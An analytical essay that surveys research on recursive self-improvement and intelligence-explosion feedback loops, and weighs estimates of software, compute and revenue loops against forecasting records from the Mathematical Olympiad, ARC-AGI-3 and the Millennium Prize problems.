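For Good's loop to keep speeding up, better AI has to keep making the next generation easier to build. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, separate the system that gets better from the process that makes it better. They call this process the improver:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here Xₖ is version k of the system, Φₖ is the feedback on how well it works, and Iₖ is the improver, which proposes, tests and selects changes. If the improver never changes, the system might still get better for many rounds, but it would not get better at improving itself. Recursive self-improvement, in their sense, requires the improver to get better too.

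Many systems described as self-improving don't clearly meet this condition. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a filter selects the useful examples, and the model trains on them before repeating the process. The model improves while the procedure stays the same. R-Zero trains one model to set problems and another to solve them, so the problems adapt as the solver improves. But this doesn't show that the system is getting better at finding new ways to train itself.

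Liu and colleagues conclude that a series of better systems is not by itself evidence that the ability to produce further improvements is growing. Repeated changes can also make a system worse, because feedback may be unreliable, errors may accumulate over rounds, and a model that tries to correct its own answers may replace correct ones with wrong ones.

A direct test would give models from several generations the same starting system to improve, with the same compute and feedback, and compare how much each one improved it. *TasteVal* and Anthropic's code-speeding test come close, because the problems stay fixed while the models change. Later models did much better on both, so AI is getting better at improving AI, at least on small, well-defined problems. But people directed the development of those models. Compounding requires each generation to help improve the next, and neither test measures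 how much of the gains came from that help.

METR tried to estimate AI's contribution, but only for one company over about a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. To show that the gains compound, METR would have to repeat the assessment over several generations of models and find that each one speeds up research by more than the last, after allowing for new staff and chips.

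## Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Nobody has yet compared several generations of models in that way, but two papers from autumn 2026 estimate the strength of the feedback loop from available figures. Cunningham and colleagues find that it is a little over half as strong as a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Tadepalli extrapolates recent trends and finds such an acceleration in 49% of simulations. Both results are uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving or whether AI researchers could make progress without more chips for their experiments.

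### How much one index point has to add

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement once around the loop. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, efficiency raises capability, and capability adds to research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of capability to efficiency × response of research effort to capability > 1

One way to estimate the return to research is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency, research staff and chips have each grown roughly threefold a year, so the estimated return is about 1.

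They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, one percent more training compute goes with a score about 0.065 points higher, and they assume that one percent more efficiency has the same effect. In the units of the equation, that response is 6.5, so each extra index point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the feedback to sustain itself. The 6.5 figure looks reasonable because effective compute grows elevenfold a year, which would imply a gain of about 16 index points a year, close to the actual gain of 15.

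The remaining link is the hardest to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI brought engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI quadruples their output, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely exaggerated. It also covers only labour, while research depends on chips too. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, which comes to about 4% per point.

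But the effect could have grown over the 16 points being averaged, and the loop's strength today depends on the latest points. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from unreleased models. If they are right, and the rise from a fourfold to a 12-fold gain took fewer than about seven index points, then the feedback over those points was above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to be rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

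The result is also sensitive to how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, the return to research would be 2.1, each point would need to add only 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. However, tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with a response of 6.5. Efficiency alone would then add 15 points a year, which is all of the index's recent growth, so the extra compute would have contributed nothing.

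Company accounts could provide a better estimate, but no developer has published the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI. If a developer divides that budget sensibly, this share shows how much its research effort depends on AI labour. Older data suggest that a gain of one index point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI labour. Even at 30%, a developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI before one point added 15% to its total research effort.

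### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work a given number of chips can do. Tadepalli separates them because the simplest growth models treat research effort as a single pool, which implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

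For the feedback to sustain itself, AI's efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever more quickly, but the tasks people still do hold up progress. If only capability improves, the same total supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks on the same chips.

The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Efficiency is growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so the return is 1.07.

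The capability return is harder to estimate because there is no public list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, assuming that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The return is then

r_C = k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of the horizon, s is the share of that growth due to software, and g_R is the growth rate of research labour. The number k describes how working hours are spread over long and short tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of k, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The number σ measures how well progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others.

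| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Each of 200,000 simulations draws a value for every input from a range based on published estimates. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, the efficiency return is the only one that does not exceed 1.

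The 49% is the share of Tadepalli's chosen ranges that meets both conditions, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Someone who chose other ranges would get a different percentage, even with the same evidence about AI. The calculation also assumes the model is correct. In the model, experiments need no chips, and it can't describe fully automated research because people always keep some of the tasks.

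The choice of evidence on efficiency matters most. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of running AI models, which alone would produce a return of about 1.4. A sixth goes to the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that inventions useful at any scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, which alone would produce a return of about 0.1. When the simulations are ranked by efficiency growth, both conditions hold in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

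The capability return seems more likely to meet the condition, though its inputs are poorly measured. Tadepalli estimates k from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour would lower the return to about 1.4. Nobody has measured σ directly, and setting it to zero would lower the return to about 1.3. The return would still meet the condition after either change alone, but both together would lower it to about 0.5, which is too low.

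METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Anthropic has a more direct measure. Its staff sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but the company published only the totals.

### Why the two papers differ

The return to research is nearly the same in both papers, at 1 in one and 1.07 in the other. Most of the disagreement arises because the papers cover different periods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of better AI on research now, when doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half in their figures. Tadepalli calculates what happens in the long run, when AI does nearly all the work and doubling efficiency nearly doubles research effort.

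So the loop could be too weak today and still become strong enough as automation spreads. If Tadepalli's central estimates are right, the gain in research effort per index point should rise with later models. If it stays near 9%, either AI is taking over research tasks more slowly than the time horizon suggests, or something outside Tadepalli's model, such as a shortage of chips, is slowing research.

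Earlier researchers estimated r, the return to research, from fields with longer records, including chess programs and image recognition. Tadepalli collects results from Ege Erdil and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, Eth and Davidson (*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, 2025), and Davidson and Houlden (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 2025).

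| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | None | 1 to 4 | Several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
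| Tadepalli (2026) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Four estimates of AI efficiency growth |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. The evidence from language models is the most relevant but covers the shortest period.

The answer also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli's central estimate counts only staff. If experimental compute also counts, and accounts for two-thirds of research spending, research effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and the same growth in efficiency gives a return of only 0.8.

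### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

The main dispute about the software loop is whether compute belongs in that calculation. Without more chips, a large AI workforce might spend its time waiting for compute, or it might design better experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and learn more from small tests.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what it implies for a feedback loop in which the supply of chips is fixed and AI can do everything a human researcher does. As before, *a* accounts for duplicated effort and *b* for ideas getting harder to find.

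| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for a software explosion | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | a > b | A return to research above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | a × labour's share of research spending > b | A return above 3, if labour's share is one-third |
| Below 1 | b < 0 | Ideas that get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

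An elasticity below 1 still allows a temporary burst of growth. Suppose labour and compute each take half the research budget. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, unlimited AI labour would then double research effort if the elasticity were 0.5, but would multiply it by 16 if the elasticity were 0.8. The feedback would eventually slow down in both cases, but in the second it could produce a great deal of change first.

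Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models' training runs, which have kept growing. Counting near-full-size experiments instead of raw computation gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

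Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as if they were replacing labour with compute. But the cost of a single full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still kept shifting their spending towards compute, which suggests that staff could not replace those experiments.

Whitfill and Wu can't say which version is right, and the data are poor. Their only figure for research compute comes from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, so in their data the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An error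 of a constant factor in the ratio would matter little, but an error that changed over time could badly distort the second result.

The first result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, yet they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

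In their summary of the argument, Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck by pointing out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so a company could keep speeding them up on the same chips. This works for an experiment that only has to reach a fixed level of capability, but not if researchers have to test each idea at the size of the newest model. Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm improves the experiment and the final training run in equal proportion, so the number of full-size experiments a company can run stays the same.

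Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but one that grew as AI improved would ease the bottleneck. The TasteVal experiments provide some evidence of a growing advantage, since the amount of chip time the leading models saved was rising quickly, but each problem was small enough to run on a single chip.

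Gundlach and colleagues' work points the other way, because a small test could undervalue inventions such as the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Cunningham and colleagues show how far this could go with an extreme example, in which A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more compute. But the historical pattern may have a less discouraging explanation. Developers were buying more compute every year, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that would work well at larger scales. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different algorithms, and past data can't show how many they would find.

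A company could test this by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both, but this would rely on their guesses.

### Loops that buy more chips

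A chip shortage matters less if AI can help supply chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that better chips already power better tools for designing chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill count the software loop as only one of three ways AI progress could feed on itself.

Revenue can also create a feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could accelerate AI progress even when the software loop is too weak to do so. The acceleration would not be self-sustaining in the narrow sense, because it would depend on growing compute, but the curve of AI capability might look the same from outside.

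*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these loops together. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes super-exponential if the combined effects outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

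The infinity deserves little weight, for the reasons Ord gives, but the simulation shows that a few weak feedback loops can combine into a strong one. A threshold calculated for software alone may therefore be too strict for predicting AI capability over several years.

There is less evidence that the economic part of the loop is strong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still finance much of their spending, so the supply of chips depends heavily on what investors expect AI to earn.

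These loops are also slower, because they depend on building factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition is one obstacle, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### A spurt in what computers can check

AI may speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but judging whether a new network design will still work at full scale takes an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI makes rapid gains on one part of the problem until another part holds it back.

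If training involves two processes that each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

The loop could also accelerate without making AI much better at most other work, because it requires only the narrow skills that improve AI. In that case, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance quickly in software, games and mathematics but slowly in messier fields.

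Some of this unevenness is already visible. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In each case, a computer can check much of the work. Meanwhile, nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on their own firms.

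An acceleration confined to a narrow range of tasks might spread to others. An AI optimising its performance on benchmarks could discover a training method that needs far fewer examples, or one that lets models keep learning while people use them. Either would help in fields where good training data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but don't estimate how likely it is.

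The calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which favours checkable tasks, so even a gain of more than 15% per point would not establish that broad capabilities were accelerating.

### How fast would it run?

Davidson and Houlden give the most explicit forecast, starting from the point where AI has fully automated AI research. According to Forethought, the research group that published their paper, they see about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here includes the usual gains from extra compute.

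Genewein and colleagues use tenfold annual growth in effective compute, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain and ten years is a 10-billion-fold gain. They estimate that software improves threefold a year, so software improvements alone would normally take about six years to produce the first gain and about 21 years to produce the second.

Four assumptions produce most of the spread in the forecast:

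- how much full automation speeds up software progress at the start,
- the return to research r,
- how far software is from its limits, and
- how quickly extra researchers working in parallel stop being useful.

The initial speed-up can matter as much as the return to research. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings of efficiency. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, ten doublings take 7.5 times as long as the first one. Efficiency now doubles about every seven and a half months, so fitting all ten into a year would require automation to make software progress almost five times as fast at the start. With r at 0.8, it would have to be about nine times as fast. A feedback loop that is slowing down could therefore still fit three years of progress into one if the initial speed-up were large enough.

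The most extreme outcomes are possible only if the limits are far enough away. A 10-billion-fold gain takes about 33 doublings, but if the best possible algorithms are only a million times as efficient as those at the start, the loop stops after about 20. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of them conceded that their estimates of the limits were especially speculative and that the range should have been much wider, which would have made very dramatic explosions more likely.

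They also use an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe what a millionfold gain might look like. A company might begin with 30,000 AIs that match top human experts and think 30 times as fast as humans. It might end with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as humans. Their lead over the top human expert might be about three times that expert's lead over a median one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published faster scenarios, including *AI 2027* (2025), which projected superintelligence in 2027. Its forecasts give a prominent role to superhuman research taste, the ability to choose research directions better than the best people can. Tadepalli includes this only as a gain in efficiency on tasks that people can also do. If taste can improve far beyond the human level, AI researchers would get more from each experiment, and both the compute bottleneck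 and Tadepalli's efficiency condition would matter less.

Other forecasters were more sceptical. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 8%. These numbers don't directly contradict Davidson and Houlden's 60%, because the forecasters also had to consider whether anyone would automate AI research by then, and they answered before Anthropic's speed-up began.

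### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). As Genewein and colleagues summarise it, even human-level AI might have effects that are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and it might arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt without great disruption.

Several of the findings above support this view. Most of the surveyed executives had seen no effect from AI, and local opposition has stopped data centres. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could do from research that it does, since regulation or slow adoption can keep people in jobs that AI could fill. Slow adoption also weakens the economic loop, because AI that few firms use well brings in less money for chips.

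These delays affect the software loop less. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the pace of change in society for some years while AI research accelerated inside a few companies. The two views would conflict once that research produced systems that could avoid the usual obstacles to adoption, for example by doing a whole job without requiring the employer to reorganise.

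## Is AI progress becoming harder to predict?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change, while Davidson and Houlden allow for ten years of AI progress in a single year, so some current forecasts will be badly wrong. Past forecasts have mostly erred by underestimating AI. This bias is different from the growing uncertainty that the prediction-horizon model implies.

An accelerating feedback loop would make forecasts miss consistently in the same direction, which forecasters can correct for. Only errors that grow in both directions would support Vinge's view.

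The test can only be partial for now, because Vinge trusted trends until smarter-than-human intelligence arrives, and AI still falls short of people at many things. The closest substitute for a full test is to look at particular tasks on which AI has recently matched or overtaken people.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets secondary-school students six hard problems over two days. In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually or in leaps, chose it because their forecasts for it differed. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He thought there was a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold within the normal time limits at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%.

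In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level. Christiano had worked out in advance that, if this happened, someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, because Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high. If no AI had won gold, that person should have given Christiano only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky (92% divided by 84%). A commenter thought this was far too much to infer from one question that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

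Both had bet against gold, so both underestimated AI. Christiano was right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He gave it under a 4% chance, and the two systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was also the hardest for the students. Few people foresaw that the systems to reach gold in 2025 would be general language models. Much of the discussion under Christiano's post was about whether special-purpose solvers could grind through geometry and inequalities.

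Larger groups did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
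| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results were better than the forecasters expected, which looks like bias. But they aren't four independent surprises, because a general improvement in language models would raise all four scores.

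Forecasters also make errors this large on questions that don't involve superhuman intelligence. The same superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the same experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. A large error about AI is therefore not enough on its own to show that forecasters have reached Vinge's boundary.

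### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasts for 2025, made around the end of 2024, were much closer to the actual results. They came from a survey of 421 people, reached mostly through the newsletter and social media of the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
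|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
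| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the forecasts' typical error (root mean square) was about 12 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 35 to 41 points, depending on whether the starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was under way. The forecasts were 6.5 points too low on average, but correcting for this would have reduced the typical error only to 10 points. Most of the error was therefore scatter from test to test, though four tests are too few to say whether the scatter was larger than in earlier years.

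RE-Bench comes closest to testing Vinge's idea, because AI scores on it rose during 2025 from well below those of human experts to slightly above them. The median forecast was almost exactly right. That result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher. Still, nothing suggests that forecasting failed when AI passed the human level.

Respondents underestimated revenue the most, partly because the survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, which is still well short because revenue grew almost fivefold.

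The respondents expected unusually fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They overestimated public concern about AI and progress on software repairs, while the more cautious forecasters of 2022 underestimated every AI result listed above. How biased forecasts look therefore depends partly on who made them. Some enthusiasts predicted far more progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

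### ARC-AGI-3

Forecasters had no past scores to extrapolate from for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions in which players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1% (ARC Prize, 2026).

| 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
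| March, leading models | Under 1% | – |
| September, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November, GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions, so the model can reuse its work. In September GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

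Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, came fairly close to predicting when a model would reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3, even though scores rose from almost nothing to perfect in eight months. In June, traders in the market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 52% chance that it would happen before January 2027. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in September, about four months before their middle estimate.

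Forecasters were less prepared for human-level scores. In May, Manifold's market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* stood at 16%, and one trader put the chance below 1%. Another asked how any model could do it in seven months when the human baseline was 100%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup, it was still 30 points short.

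Much of the uncertainty was therefore about how to measure the models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same model, GPT-5.6, scored three times as high once it could retain its reasoning and condense long sessions. ARC Prize had also made the scoring more generous after the launch, so the March and September figures aren't strictly comparable. Someone who predicted exactly how capable the models would become could still have been far off on the score.

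A good score also did not require a company's largest model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard while running for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. The system recorded the rules it had confirmed or ruled out and saved useful scripts for later. Frieder credits many small design choices rather than a single breakthrough, which makes the result hard to forecast from a trend in model size.

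### The Millennium Prize problems

Forecasters fared worse on the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven questions in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

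| Forecast | Made in | Chance that AI solves, or helps to solve, one |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the LEAP panel | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Manifold | July 2025 | 31% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 |

The first row comes from *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts by the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The others are from the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024).

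Most of these forecasts also depended on formal requirements, so they were better than they look. The LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. A solution published in September 2026 therefore can't qualify before late 2028. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 for this reason, and that forecast will probably prove right even though the solution came early. The Metaculus question requires the AI to work independently and the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and only 17 people had answered it.

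The experts' reasons are more informative than their forecasts. Many of those with low forecasts thought that language models could not produce the necessary ideas and that AI would need an entirely new design. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, which was a sensible base rate for human mathematicians but gave little evidence of what large teams of AI agents could do.

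This is the best evidence in the record for Vinge's worry, because a rate measured on human work stopped applying once machines did the work. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, got the timing nearly right. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes, which a different company solved 20 months after he spoke. By contrast, the Clay Institute's president said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

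Hassabis knew about a project that most forecasters could only guess at. Mayland called the statement the biggest influence on his forecast, and his 40% for 2030 was twice the panel's median. If better-informed people forecast better, at least some of the error comes from secrecy rather than the limits of the human mind.

### How simple trend lines compare

Across the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are known, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the formula. Only some of these questions were about AI. Many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which a formula predicts well.

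A more recent forecasting question, which LEAP asked in April 2026, concerns AI alone. It asked what would be the longest task an AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The calculation below extrapolates from that figure using the two doubling times METR found for the 50% horizon, assuming that the 80% horizon grows at the same pace.

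| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours |
|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 |
| Trend since 2019 (doubling every 196 days) | 3.7 |
| Trend since 2023 (doubling every 131 days) | 5.8 |

The experts' forecast was slightly below even the slower trend. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes. The forecast for the whole year had nearly come true within three weeks. A panellist who had extended the recent trend would probably have done better. It may be hard to say how much better, because METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the newest systems well.

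Trend lines have erred in the same direction, but by less. The November record on Epoch AI's capabilities index was at the upper edge of the range predicted by its straight-line trend. If the boundary were near and forecasts had begun to fail in Vinge's sense, scores should scatter more widely on both sides of the line. So far the scatter has not clearly increased, and the latest record was above the line, as one would expect if growth were speeding up.

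Trend lines work for broad measures and for quantities with past data, but they would not have helped anyone predict how AI would do on the Riemann hypothesis. The general level of AI ability has been easier to predict than which problem it would solve next, just as the result of a chess game can be easier to predict than the moves.

According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. These reversals suggest real uncertainty, since forecasters correcting a steady bias would keep revising in the same direction. But the swings show no sign yet of growing. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the project says that its dates had become only slightly earlier and that it felt somewhat more confident in them.

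Language models may also help people forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters using the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, so lower is better. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated that trend to estimate that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

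Sources disagree about whether that forecast has come true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* announces the milestone, although its data for May 2026 still showed AI well behind professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* finds the professionals still ahead of any individual bot. It also cautions against relying on studies that test AI on questions with known answers, because the answers can leak into the test. If AI does overtake the best human forecasters, how far ahead people can predict will depend less on the limits of the unaided human mind.

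### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not come earlier, and the rest of the forecast is still open. He gave a range partly because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising success within thirty years.

Vinge's window depended on hardware. He described a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than people assumed, which could have left the computers of the time short by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge thought, the singularity might never come. He deserves some credit for stating what would make his forecast fail.

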